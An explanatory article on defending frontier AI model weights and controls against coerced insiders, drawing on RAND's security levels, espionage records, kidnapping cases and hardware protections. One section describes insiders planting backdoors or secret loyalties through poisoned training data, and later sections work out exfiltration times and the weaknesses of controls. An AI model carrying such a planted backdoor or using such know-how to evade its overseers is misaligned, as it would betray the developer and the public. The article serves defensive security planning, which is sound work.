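# Protecting frontier AI model weights and controls against coerced insiders

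## What a coerced employee could be made to hand over

A frontier AI model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Only a few companies build such models, and each employs people whose access would let them copy the model, alter it or change how it runs. A coerced insider is one of these people acting for someone else under threat. The coercer may be a single criminal, a gang or a government, and may threaten to expose a secret, bring a criminal charge or hurt a relative. Protection against coerced insiders is the part of information security that tries to arrange access so that a threatened employee cannot hand over control and a coercer gains little from making threats. It borrows from nuclear custody, alarm systems and election cryptography, where designers have long had to plan for people acting under threat.

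### Weights, training runs and deployment switches

A modern AI model's weights are a very large set of numbers that computers adjust little by little during training until the model's outputs are good. They hold what the model has learned, and anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research organisation RAND (2024), explains that a thief needs little else. RAND priced the computing power to run the model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), and a thief might infer the model's architecture, the layout into which the numbers fit, from the weights themselves. The thief also avoids the cost of training, which was a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) compares stolen weights to openly published ones, except that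 the thief may run them without any of the developer's safeguards.

Few employees need direct access to the weights. Most send the model text and get text back. Direct access is necessary for training, running the model, fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) and research into the model's internal workings. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) would confine all of that work to weight enclaves, isolated parts of the network where systems may access the weights. RAND suggested allowing at most 100 people to run their own code against the weights through a channel that limits output, 50 to work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 to make copies. Some experts RAND interviewed wanted the number of people with access in the low tens, while others thought such a reduction unnecessary or unworkable.

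A training run is the computation that produces the weights, together with its data, its code and the checkpoints, or snapshots, that engineers save along the way. A coercer who gains access to a training run through an employee can corrupt the model, which the company then deploys itself. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish sabotage, which makes the model worse and tends to show up in performance tests, from subversion, which plants behaviour that serves the attacker. Subversion can involve a backdoor, which is a behaviour that stays dormant until a certain phrase or setting triggers it, or a secret loyalty, where the model works for the attacker in many situations without any trigger.

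Insiders matter more for data poisoning than for many other attacks. Much of the text for the first stage of training comes from the public web, so an outsider can plant poisoned pages there and hope that some survive the company's filters. Data for the later stages, where the company shapes how the model behaves, is mostly private. An employee can reach it, and can read the filtering code and write poison that passes. Very little poison may be needed. Banerjee and Aarne cite work by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to put a backdoor into models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Banerjee and Aarne worry about executives, who can often override security controls, and also about junior researchers and engineers, who work directly with data, training code and weights under little oversight. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*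 (2026) makes a similar point, that an insider with legitimate access doesn't need the elaborate intrusion an outsider would.

A deployment switch is any control that releases, changes, restarts or stops a model in use, such as the permission to publish a new version, the safety filter settings or the emergency stop. Operations engineers and on-call staff work these controls, and senior managers can usually overrule those staff. Some switches act by default. For example, OpenAI halts a flagged process if its staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. This rule is sensible, but it gives a coercer a reason to threaten anyone authorized to declare a false alarm.

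Control of a running service is worth less than a copy of the model's weights, because the company can take back control. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case that did not involve coercion. A few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a password that lets a program query a model, and used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the path they used included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, with no filter blocking dangerous biology. Nobody took weights, and Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning of it, which it could not have done if the contractors had left with a copy.

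### The insider who would rather refuse

Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, define an insider as someone who betrays trust by acting in potentially harmful ways. They think the insiders who could do the most harm are those recruited and directed by a capable outsider, such as a crime group or a hostile intelligence service. A coerced employee may well be one of these, but "betrays trust" is an odd description of someone acting because their child is in danger. It helps to ask what each kind of insider knows and wants.

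A coerced insider understands that the act is wrong and would rather not do it. A bribed insider knows what the buyer is after and wants the deal to go through. An ideological insider acts for a cause and would do so unpaid. A deceived insider believes the task is legitimate, like the person in RAND's example who takes money to try out a new demo product. A careless insider helps a thief unintentionally, for example by leaving a password where the thief can find it.

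People can move between these categories. RAND describes a common method of extortion in which the adversary persuades someone to take a small illegitimate step, such as copying one file, and then threatens to report it unless the person does more. That person now has something to hide from their employer, so asking for help is risky. An employee whose family is under threat has done nothing wrong and might report the threat early if there is a safe, confidential way to do so. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies tell regulators whether they have such channels and whether staff learn to recognise coercion.

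Hiring checks offer limited protection against coercion. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that commercial background checks cannot identify financial vulnerability to blackmail or susceptibility to coercion. Even a perfect check could not solve the problem, because almost everyone has a loved one who could be threatened. Deterrence is also weak, because although the prospect of prison may stop a person from taking a bribe, a coerced employee already faces something that seems worse.

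Unlike a bribed employee, a coerced one might warn the company through a duress signal, a hidden message that the sender is under threat, sent while appearing to comply. *Ask for Alice* (2023) describes the usual form, in which the user has a second login secret that raises a silent alarm when entered. However, the victim most wants the threat to end, and obeying may look like the safest way to end it. A frightened employee won't use a duress signal against a violent coercer unless it is both easy to send and hard to detect.

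### What the coercer can see, check and sustain

Five features of the coercer matter more when designing defenses than whether the coercer is a state or a criminal gang. A patient gang with an informer inside the company may be a worse threat than a hurried intelligence officer.

Voting researchers have worked longest on the problem of a coercer who watches the victim live. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) calls a voting scheme coercion resistant if a voter can vote in such a way that the coercer cannot tell whether she followed instructions. She cannot do this if the coercer can monitor her throughout the act of voting, which the polling booth exists to prevent. An AI company could similarly have staff approve sensitive operations in a guarded room without phones, but staff who can give approval from a laptop at home would not have this protection. A coercer can also watch remotely.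 The adversary in *Ask for Alice* has a high degree of control over the network through which the victim would call for help.

A coercer who demands model weights or a backdoor can check whether the employee complied. They can run the file and compare its answers with those of the company's public model, or try the backdoor's trigger after the model is released. A secret ballot prevents this kind of check by concealing how each person voted, and a company can sometimes similarly conceal what each employee did. If several people must approve an operation and it fails, a coercer who sees only the failure cannot tell whether the threatened employee or a colleague refused.

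Coercers differ in how long they can apply pressure. A kidnapper may be able to hold someone for a night, but a government with the victim's parents inside its borders can keep making new demands for years. *Plausible Deniability in Fully Homomorphic Computation* (2026), which concerns computing on encrypted data, models coercion as a game of repeated rounds. The victim prepares L computations, at least two, and the coercer gets t rounds of demands, with t smaller than L, so the guarantee covers only a limited number of demands. A cover story may also survive one round of questions and fail on a later one.

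Someone with a knife and an employee's address can threaten that employee, but threatening three employees at the same moment, without any of them alerting the others, takes an organisation.

*Knowledge of the defences.* Designers should assume that the coercer knows a good deal, because employees leave, talk and get questioned. It is harder to tell whether a defence still works once the coercer knows about it. *Can the Government Compel Decryption?* (2022) examines devices with a duress password, which opens the device but shows something other than its true contents. It argues that a court might compel a person to enter a password even when the government knows the device has this feature, and that the person would still be free to enter the duress one. A kidnapper is under no such legal restraint. One who knows about the feature may not be able to tell which password the victim entered,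 but can keep hurting the victim in case there is another, so this knowledge can put the victim in more danger.

### Three kinds of defence

The most dependable defence is to make the employee unable to comply. One such control is an output limit, a hardware cap on how much data can leave an enclave. Another is a quorum, which allows an operation on the weights only when at least k of n custodians act together. A custodian is an employee whose approval or share of a key counts towards the quorum. These controls work equally well against employees who are bribed or deceived, because they don't depend on the employee's motive. They protect the employee best when everyone knows about them, since a coercer has less reason to threaten a custodian who can release nothing alone. A coercer who learns this only after making a threat may mistake the employee's inability for defiance.

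Another approach lets the employee pretend to comply. A panic password appears to work but also sends a duress signal. A fake credential looks real to the coercer but has no effect when used. These devices depend on the victim having the courage to use them and the coercer being unable to watch or check. They suit approvals and logins better than files of weights, because the recipient of a file can test it.

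Finally, the company can try to *notice compliance in time to undo it*. The main tool is a delay window, an enforced wait after an action is approved and before it takes effect, during which someone can cancel it. How much this helps depends on the asset. A company can restore a running service in minutes. It can replace a corrupted model with an earlier checkpoint if it finds the corruption and knows which checkpoint is clean, though it cannot recall the code or advice that the bad model has already given people. Once a complete copy of the weights is outside the company, no remedy is left, so the company has to detect the theft before the last useful portion leaves.

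### Keys, signatures and sealed hardware

Several of these defences rely on cryptography. A program encrypts data by scrambling them with a key, which is a long secret number. A thief who takes encrypted weights without the right key cannot use them.

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The owner keeps one key private and uses it to compute a short code from a file. Anyone can use the other, public key to check that the code came from the private key and that the file has not changed at all since. Banerjee and Aarne recommend signing checkpoints at each stage of development, to stop an attacker from swapping in a poisoned model trained elsewhere. Thiergart and colleagues would allow only signed code to run in a weight enclave. However, a signature does not show whether the signer was coerced, because an employee under threat produces the same valid signature as one acting freely.

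A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and uses them on request without releasing them. *Chill-Pass* (2016), a paper on logins that resist force, distinguishes coercers who try to make the victim hand over a credential from those who make the victim log in and give them access. If the key never leaves the module, the employee cannot hand it over. The coercer must instead bring the employee to the device, or direct the employee's actions there, at a place and time where guards or colleagues may notice and logs may record what happens. RAND warns that skilled state actors can break into such hardware, by drilling or freezing it among other methods, so the module makes an attack harder but not impossible.

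### RAND's five security levels

Companies and researchers usually describe the protection of weights on RAND's scale, which defines each level by the attackers a system can probably stop.

| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyists, untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate efforts | Individual hackers, capable groups on low-priority jobs |
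| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Famous criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | Intelligence agencies able to mount over 100 such operations a year |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | The handful of operations such a state cares about most |

RAND sets a weaker standard for SL5 than for the other levels, requiring only that one could plausibly say the system would stop most such operations. In 2024, it judged SL5 out of reach. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029, which would mean defending against an adversary with the equivalent of 1,000 expert staff and up to $1 billion.

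Coerced insiders fit poorly into RAND's security levels. RAND groups insiders with crime syndicates at SL3 because robust defence against either costs about the same. But an employee under threat from an intelligence service has that service's planning, tools and patience behind them, so they belong at SL4 or SL5 even if their job is junior.

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard excluded "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" from its scope, according to policy text quoted in *anthropic is probably not meeting its rsp security*. The policy counts any insider as sophisticated, whatever their skill, if they have access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access, and these are the people a coercer would pick. Delaney and colleagues quote a company risk report from February 2026 that still left sophisticated insiders out of scope. The 2026 version of the policy,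 however, recommends that the industry guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive, and names SL4, as thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

Outsiders can't easily tell how secure the companies are today. *Closing the AI Security Gap* rates the frontier companies at roughly SL3, which is too low to stop a state. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* says it is impossible to determine each company's exact level, and notes that Google described its Gemini 2.5 model as aligned with SL2.

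### An imaginary company

Suppose a company has one frontier model whose weights fill 2 terabytes. Hardware at the edge of the enclave that holds the weights limits outgoing data to 10 megabytes a second. Any release of the weights needs approval from any three of five custodians and takes effect after 24 hours, during which the company can cancel it. These figures are rounded for easy arithmetic and are not recommended settings.

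A coercer must control three custodians to get a release approved, and must then keep all three quiet for a day. The coercer could instead threaten an engineer who works inside the enclave and have the weights sent out over the ordinary channel. At 10 megabytes a second, the full 2 terabytes would take about 56 hours to send, if nobody noticed and no other traffic used the line. About 43 percent of the file, or 864 gigabytes, could leave in the first 24 hours.

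These numbers don't matter to a coercer who wants a corrupted model. A researcher under threat could plant a backdoor by adding 250 documents to the training data, without sending anything out of the enclave or asking a custodian for a release. Three custodians could later approve the finished model in good faith and release the backdoor with it.

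## How often insiders are coerced, and how it has been done

How much a company should spend on protecting its custodians depends on how likely anyone is to threaten them, and nobody has a good estimate of that. Few of the Americans caught spying since 1947 were coerced. Coercion suits robbers and kidnappers better, because they want one thing from one person and then want to leave. Someone trying to steal model weights could resemble a spy or a robber, so the records of both kinds of crime are relevant.

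### What RAND's experts thought possible

RAND listed 38 ways an attacker might get at model weights and sorted them into nine categories. One category, human intelligence, covers attacks that work by influencing people. Extortion is one of its five entries, alongside bribery and planting a candidate in a job. The threats RAND considers range from a $1,000 offer for a favour, made through a local criminal, to the kidnapping and torture of relatives. Harsher methods are harder to carry out and riskier for the attacker.

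RAND then asked experts to rate from 1 to 5 how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method. The classes match the five security levels. The scores for extortion were as follows.

| Attacker's resources | Score | Estimated chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| One amateur, several days, up to $1,000 | 1 | Up to 20% |
| One professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | 1 | Up to 20% |
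| Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | 4 | 60–80% |
| 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, state support | 4 | 60–80% |
| 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, state support | 5 | Over 80% |

For these percentages, RAND assumed that the target was an average technology company with only basic security, and counted an attack as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if further steps remained. A score of 4 for crime syndicates therefore doesn't mean that a syndicate would probably steal a frontier AI company's model. Each score describes the most capable attacker in its class, and measures how likely an attempt is to succeed, not how often anyone tries.

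The jump from 1 to 4 probably reflects what happens after the threat is made. RAND writes that even minor criminals can find out where a person lives and threaten to stab them. But an amateur may not know what to ask an engineer for, or what to do with the access the engineer provides. Even a score of 1 allows for up to a 20 percent chance of success, and the risk grows if many people try. If five amateurs each had a 20 percent chance, and their attempts were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent.

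The experts gave bribery the same five scores as extortion. The exact numbers are too uncertain to rely on, though. RAND interviewed 32 people, two of them specialists in insider threats, and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the methods. RAND describes the scores as a rough centre of opinion rather than an average, and human intelligence was among the categories on which opinions varied most. As a rule, RAND's scheme calls for defences against a method from the lowest security level at which its score exceeds 1, so a company aiming for SL3 should already be planning for extortion.

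RAND gives two real examples of extortion. Russia was accused of forcing Ukrainian intelligence officers to spy by threatening to kill their families, and China has reportedly threatened exiles around the world on a very large scale. Both examples involve states that can threaten people abroad, and neither involves an AI company.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by RAND researchers, covers the techniques and know-how behind AI models rather than the weights. It kept extortion in a list of 44 methods and added seduction as a separate entry. Twenty experts contributed to its workshop in May 2025, and the participants consistently named human intelligence as their top concern. This is not strong support for worrying about coercion, because the main risk the paper describes under this heading is the much more ordinary problem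 of employees accidentally revealing information in conversation, at conferences or at parties.

### Why Americans have spied

Writers on espionage often sum up its motives as MICE, which stands for money, ideology, compromise or coercion, and ego. Charney (2014), in *The Psychology of Espionage*, traces the idea to Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who defected to the United States in 1979 and later set out the four motives in a memoir. Coercion accounts for far less than a quarter of actual cases, despite being listed as one of the four motives.

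The best data come from the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), a US defence research body that has kept a database of American spies for decades. Its fourth report, *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), examined 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offences and divided them into three groups by when they began. The researchers identified each person's motives from published sources and, where there were several, chose the main one. The table shows how many people had each main motive.

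| Main motive | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 | 47 | 25 | 102 |
| Divided loyalties | 15 | 13 | 24 | 52 |
| Disgruntlement | 12 | 5 | 10 | 27 |
| Ingratiation | 5 | 7 | 7 | 19 |
| Coercion | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Thrills or recognition | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Money was the main motive for almost half of these people, and loyalty to another country or cause for a quarter. Coercion was the main motive for about 2 percent, all of whom began before 1980. Herbig also counted people for whom a motive played any part. By that count, coercion affected 11 of 209 people, or about 5 percent, with seven in the earliest group and two in each later group.

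*Cold War Spies* (Taylor and Snow, 2010) similarly found that money was the primary motive in 55.4 percent of cases, including those in which the police arrested the spy before any payment. Its chart of motives by decade has lines for money, ideology, ingratiation and disgruntlement, but none for coercion.

Coercion looks slightly less rare if we count only spies who were recruited, since volunteers don't need to be threatened. Of the 67 people in Herbig's data who began spying after 1989, about 40 percent, or roughly 27, were recruits. If the two people whose cases involved some element of coercion were both recruits, coercion played a part in about 7 percent of recruitments. That is still a small share, and there are too few cases to conclude much more.

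Herbig plausibly attributed the decline to the weakening of two threats that had accounted for most coercion. Communist governments could threaten people whose relatives lived behind the Iron Curtain, until the Soviet bloc collapsed. Blackmailers could threaten to reveal that someone was gay, but this became less effective as American law and attitudes changed. Herbig also thought it conceivable that terrorists would use new forms of violent coercion.

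Some governments can still put pressure on people through relatives who live under their rule. An engineer whose parents live under an authoritarian government today is in much the same position as an American with relatives in East Germany in 1960. The database lists few known American spies who acted under such pressure after the Cold War, although some governments certainly had the means to apply it.

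### What the espionage record misses

A database of offenders can include coerced employees only if they at least began to comply and were then caught. It leaves out those who reported the threat instead and those who complied without anyone noticing. RAND's interviewees from national security said that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

That is a reason to expect more attacks of every kind than the public record contains, but by itself it doesn't suggest that a larger share involve coercion. If paid and threatened spies escape detection equally often, the true share is the same as the recorded one. It would be larger only if coercion were more likely to stay hidden than other methods.

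One reason is that cases involving both payment and coercion tend to be recorded as financially motivated. If extortion begins with a small paid favour, investigators will find the payment easily, but the later threat may have been a single remark over dinner.

Herbig's account of Gregg Bergersen shows how close an espionage case can come to coercion without anyone making a threat. Bergersen was a weapons analyst at the Pentagon. Tai Shen Kuo, a businessman working for a Chinese contact, took him to restaurants, paid for trips to Las Vegas and raised the prospect of a well-paid job. Kuo first asked for open reports and plans, and later for restricted or even classified ones. A hidden camera recorded Bergersen worrying that he would go to jail if anyone found out, just before Kuo copied out parts of a classified report. Herbig lists Bergersen's motives as money, a wish to please Kuo, and recognition,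 which seems right. But by then Kuo knew enough to ruin him, and could have threatened him if the friendship had cooled.

The database also leaves out foreign citizens, such as Kuo's courier, a Chinese national who went to prison for her part in the operation. A much broader count by the Cato Institute (2021), a think tank, found 1,485 people who spied on American soil between 1990 and 2019, against governments or private organisations, including 890 who were born abroad. Some of those 890 will have been US citizens, and the two counts differ in years and definitions, but Herbig's 67 recent cases are clearly a small part of the whole. People with family in the country that recruits them are the easiest to threaten through relatives, and a database restricted to US citizens will miss many of them.

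There is also a bias toward overcounting coercion, because anyone facing decades in prison has a strong incentive to claim that they acted under threat. Herbig observes that captured spies tend to be generous to themselves when they recall the pressures they were under, and in some cases these later justifications were the only evidence of motive. If claims of coercion had been common and believable, coercion would appear more often in the record. For it to match money as a main motive in the group that began after 1989, the record would have to be missing 25 coerced spies, when it contains 67 spies in total. Some undercounting is likely, but an undercount that large is hard to believe.

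A better reason for caution about these figures is that they describe classic espionage, which takes time. John Walker spied on the US Navy for about 20 years, and Walter and Gwendolyn Myers spied for Cuba for three decades. A handler who needs someone to keep supplying secrets for years is probably better off with a willing partner, because a threatened employee has thousands of chances to confess and an intelligence service can't hold a family hostage for 20 years without someone noticing. Stealing weights may take only a few days, after which the thief no longer needs the employee.

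### One night, one household

Threatening an employee's family to get at the employer's money is called a tiger kidnapping. The best-known example is the Northern Bank robbery in Belfast. On the evening of 19 December 2004, armed men went to the homes of two bank officials, Chris Ward and Kevin McMullan. They held Ward's family at home and took McMullan's wife elsewhere. The next day both men went to work at the bank's headquarters as though nothing had happened. Late in the afternoon Ward carried about £1 million out of the building in a sports bag, apparently as a test. After closing time the two men let the gang load a van with cash from the vault area. The gang took about £26.5 million in total.

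Taking two households would make sense if no single official could open the vault. If the bank did require two people, the rule made the robbery harder but didn't prevent it, because the gang could find out who they were and reach both on the same night.

The gang had to control the two households for about a day. In the imaginary company with a 24-hour delay on releases, a gang working at the same speed would have an approval but no weights at the end of that day, and would have to keep every family quiet for another day. That would be harder, but not obviously impossible for a gang that had managed the first day. When someone carried £1 million out of the bank in the sports bag without attracting attention, the gang learned that it could safely go on.

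Prosecutors later charged Ward with taking part in the robbery, and he was acquitted in 2008. An employee who knows of the case might reasonably fear that reporting a threat, or surviving one, would lead to years under suspicion.

Newer examples come from cryptocurrency. Someone who holds the private key to a digital wallet can usually send its contents anywhere within minutes, and no bank can reverse the payment. When criminals use violence or threats to get such a key, security engineers call it a wrench attack, because hitting the owner with a wrench is easier than breaking the encryption. In January 2025, kidnappers in France seized David Balland, a co-founder of the wallet manufacturer Ledger, and his wife. They cut off one of his fingers and demanded a ransom in cryptocurrency from another co-founder. Police freed the couple within days.

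Public lists of such attacks, assembled mainly from news reports, contain several dozen for 2025 but probably miss many. For *Investigating Wrench Attacks* (2024), Marilyne Ordekian and colleagues interviewed victims and experts and examined news articles and online forums. They found that victims often stayed silent because they feared a second attack. The attackers ranged from organised gangs to friends and relatives. Technical skill offered little protection, since the victims included people with advanced knowledge of security.

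Cryptocurrency is close to the worst case for a coerced custodian. One person can hand over everything in minutes without anyone else's agreement, and the coercer can confirm the transfer on a public ledger. An AI company that let one engineer copy the weights onto a drive would be similarly vulnerable, although the kidnapper would still need a buyer or a use for the stolen model. The experience of cryptocurrency victims suggests that criminals will turn to violence when one person controls something very valuable, even without a state's backing.

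Some coercers want something other than money. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, Belgian police searched a suspect's home and found about ten hours of video from a hidden camera pointed at the house of a senior official at the nuclear research centre in Mol, which holds radioactive material. The video showed when the official came and went. Belgian authorities confirmed the discovery in early 2016. One plausible explanation is that the suspect's group considered kidnapping the official or a relative to obtain some of that material. No kidnapping took place, and the purpose of the filming never became entirely clear.

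Filming a house costs little and leaves no trace in the employer's systems, so a company that watches only its own networks would miss this kind of preparation. The official in Mol or a neighbour might have noticed the camera, but the police found the video while investigating something else.

### AI companies in 2026

According to Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, Anthropic warned investors that state-backed actors and competitors might pressure its employees after they join. The warning was in a securities filing before the company's stock market listing in November. Anthropic also wrote in the filing that it had already been the target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities".

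Anthropic says that fake applicants have already appeared and expects more of them, but in Constantin's account, pressure on existing staff is only something that could happen. Companies going public have good legal reasons to list every risk they can think of, so the filing is evidence that Anthropic's lawyers take the possibility seriously, not that anyone has threatened an employee. Anthropic and OpenAI have both hired from American intelligence agencies as part of their response to espionage.

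Constantin also mentions a Russian charged with stalking employees of Palantir, an American data-analysis company that does extensive work for governments. Following someone can be preparation for a threat, as it may have been in Belgium, but the charge alone doesn't establish that the accused wanted access to anything at Palantir.

The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) describes the most detailed case. According to the department, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco on about 30 September 2026. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper about two days earlier, and its contents were encrypted. Security cameras had recorded Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who joined the company in July 2025, on several dates near the room,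 which he had no authority to use. Authorities arrested him on 9 October, and prosecutors charged him with intercepting or trying to intercept oral communications.

Prosecutors have since alleged that Alfozan was often in touch with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family, who tried several times to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia (Al-Monitor, *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, 2026). They also cited an offer by the Saudi consulate to help fund his release (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial*, 2026, summarizing reporting by WIRED). In November they said he had also uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones (Moon, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, 2026).

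None of these accounts includes an allegation that anyone coerced Alfozan. Prosecutors quoted by Al-Monitor suggested that he wanted to improve his business prospects, help a foreign government, or both. In Herbig's terms, these motives are money and divided loyalties, the two most common in the American record.

The travel of Alfozan's family might raise suspicions of coercion, since a family in another country can be used to apply pressure. Prosecutors allege that his wife and infant son left for Saudi Arabia in October on tickets bought by a Saudi military official, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026). Bot Mutiny reports instead that the Saudi government bought a ticket for travel a few days after the arrest, and that the wife left sooner than that. But a government may also simply help the family of a citizen in trouble, and prosecutors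 cited the tickets to argue that Alfozan might flee.

The case is at an early stage, and no court has found that Alfozan planted the recorder or passed anything to anyone. A judge ordered him held without bail on 19 October. Five days later, investigators were considering a further charge of economic espionage but had not filed one, according to EconoTimes' *FBI Weighs Additional Economic Espionage Charge in OpenAI Recorder Case* (2026). According to Combs's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026), Alfozan was free on bond by 25 November, and his lawyer said he looked forward to defending the case.

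Whoever planted the recorder was after conversations, which are far easier to carry away than weights. A few minutes of speech can contain a research idea or a product plan. Requiring a quorum of custodians and limiting outgoing data would not stop someone from putting a recorder in a meeting room, whether they acted out of greed, loyalty to another country or fear.

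## Keeping the weights from leaving, whoever asks

A coercer cannot get the weights from an employee who has no copy and no way to make one, so this protection does not depend on the victim's courage. To build it, a company has to remove, one at a time, the ordinary ways engineers handle large files. Some of these changes take little money or effort. Others would slow research considerably, and one depends on security features that current AI chips only partly have.

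### Fewer copies and fewer people

If a laptop holds the weights, a kidnapper needs only the laptop and its password to steal them. RAND rules this out from SL2 upwards, where weights may exist only on servers. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the task force that wrote the draft SL5 standard, said in a May 2025 talk, *Security*, that researchers' laptops sometimes still held weights. At SL3, RAND wants the company to keep the weights in a few centrally managed places and stop researchers from making further copies. Each full copy, such as one for a new data centre, needs approval from several people, including a senior executive.

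RAND's experts disagree about whether to cut the number of people with access to the low tens. Suppose a coercer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking any given employee each year. With 100 people on the access list, the chance that at least one gives way in a year is about 10 percent, and with 20 people it is about 2 percent. This supports the stricter experts if threats are more or less random. But a state that has decided to take the weights will look for the person on the list who is easiest to threaten, and a list of 20 is probably long enough to include someone it can coerce.

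So what each person can do with their access matters at least as much as how many people have it. RAND makes the related point that narrower interfaces ease the conflict between security and productivity, which underlies the argument over how many people should have access.

### Interfaces in place of files

A researcher who can open the weights as a file can also copy them. For SL3, RAND proposes replacing file access with one of three arrangements.

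One way to protect the weights is to allow access only through a set of functions that the security team has reviewed. Customers send text and get text back. Researchers who fine-tune the model send in data, receive the output of the model's last layer and send back corrections, without seeing the weights. The reviewers have to consider what someone could extract over many calls, because even a function that returns one weight at a time could be used to copy the whole model.

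Another arrangement lets approved researchers run any code on a server that limits how much data can leave. RAND suggests a quota of 1 gigabyte a month for each researcher and a maximum of, say, 50 accounts. At the imaginary company, one coerced researcher would need about 167 years to take out 2 terabytes, and all 50 together would need 40 months. But these quotas are too generous by RAND's own standard, which is to keep total output per year below 1 percent of the size of the weights. That limit is 20 gigabytes here, and two researchers using their full quotas would take out 24 gigabytes a year.

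The last option is a sealed room. Engineers inside can run and look at anything, but the computers connect to nothing outside and nobody may carry electronics in or out. Only what people remember or write on paper can leave. The room is expensive, and guards will find it harder to enforce the ban on electronics as devices get smaller.

RAND concedes that many existing workflows fit none of the three. Popular tools for debugging and for interpretability research, which studies how models work internally, give users full access to the weights.

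### No live sessions, no unsigned code

Thiergart and colleagues are stricter and would ban interactive coding in the weight enclave, so that nobody could type a command and see what it does to the weights. Since the enclave runs only signed code, every program would have to pass testing before anyone signed it.

The ban on live sessions is particularly useful against coercion. A coercer on the phone to an engineer with a live session can dictate commands, hear the results and try again. Under the ban, the engineer has to submit a program and wait while colleagues who are under no threat examine it. The coercer would need code that looks innocent to specialists, and would probably have only a few chances. Coercers would then have reason to threaten the reviewers and signers, so no single person should be able to complete the review and signing alone.

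These restrictions hinder research, which involves a lot of trying things to see what happens. Thiergart and colleagues propose doing most of that work in a wider secure network around the enclaves, where people and AI models could run unreviewed experiments on confined machines that cannot reach the weights. This suits people who need only the model's answers, but not interpretability researchers, who need the weights themselves and often don't know in advance what they want to look at. RAND's experts disagreed most about measures of this kind, which do a lot of harm to productivity and culture in return for protection at SL4 and SL5.

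### Decrypting only inside the chip

A company can encrypt its weights on disk and on the network, but a chip has to decrypt them before it can compute with them. On an ordinary server, the decrypted weights sit in memory that the machine's administrator can read. An administrator under threat could copy them without the key.

Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. The processor has a protected region, called a trusted execution environment, whose contents the rest of the machine cannot read. An AI chip with this feature carries a secret identity key from the factory. When it starts up, it measures its software and signs the result, a step known as attestation. The system that supplies the weights checks the signature and sends the encrypted weights only if the chip is genuine and runs approved software. The chip decrypts them internally and outputs only the model's answers. RAND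 adds that the encryption key should originate inside the protected region and never leave it.

Despite their many other disagreements, the experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was the right next step. But RAND judged in mid-2024 that the technology for AI chips was not ready for production, and Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in March 2026. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a protected region in the server's main processor to isolate memory and check code, so the AI chip alone cannot guarantee either. Manufacturers also exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees, which matters for coerced insiders because a data-centre technician has physical access to the hardware.

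Current chips also have no defence against composition attacks, in which an attacker runs several approved operations in an unintended order to leak data that none would leak alone. A 2024 research design called Ascend-CC has firmware check the sequence of tasks, without needing to trust the main processor. Engineers could also merge operations into larger blocks and verify that no combination of blocks leaks anything. It is uncertain whether either method can handle the full range of training and research. Chip makers need years to add such features, and Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether suitable chips will arrive in time.

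At SL5, RAND would also abolish key recovery, so a company that loses a key loses access to whatever that key protected. A recovery procedure needs staff to run it, and a coercer can threaten them too. The company could guard against lost keys by keeping other copies under other keys.

### How long a leak takes

An output limit is there for the day when the other controls fail. Suppose someone has found a way to send data out of the enclave. The time they need is

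T = S / (c × f × r)

where S is the size of the weights, r is the limit, f is the fraction of the channel the thief can use and c is the factor by which the thief has compressed the file. With no compression and the whole channel, this gives the imaginary company's 56 hours, or about 2.3 days. A thief who took the whole channel would block all normal traffic, and someone would notice. One who hides in 1 percent of it needs 100 times as long, about 231 days.

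| Compression | Size to send | Whole channel | 1 percent of the channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 TB | 56 hours | 231 days |
| 4-fold | 500 GB | 14 hours | 58 days |
| 16-fold | 125 GB | 3.5 hours | 14 days |
| 100-fold | 20 GB | 33 minutes | 2.3 days |

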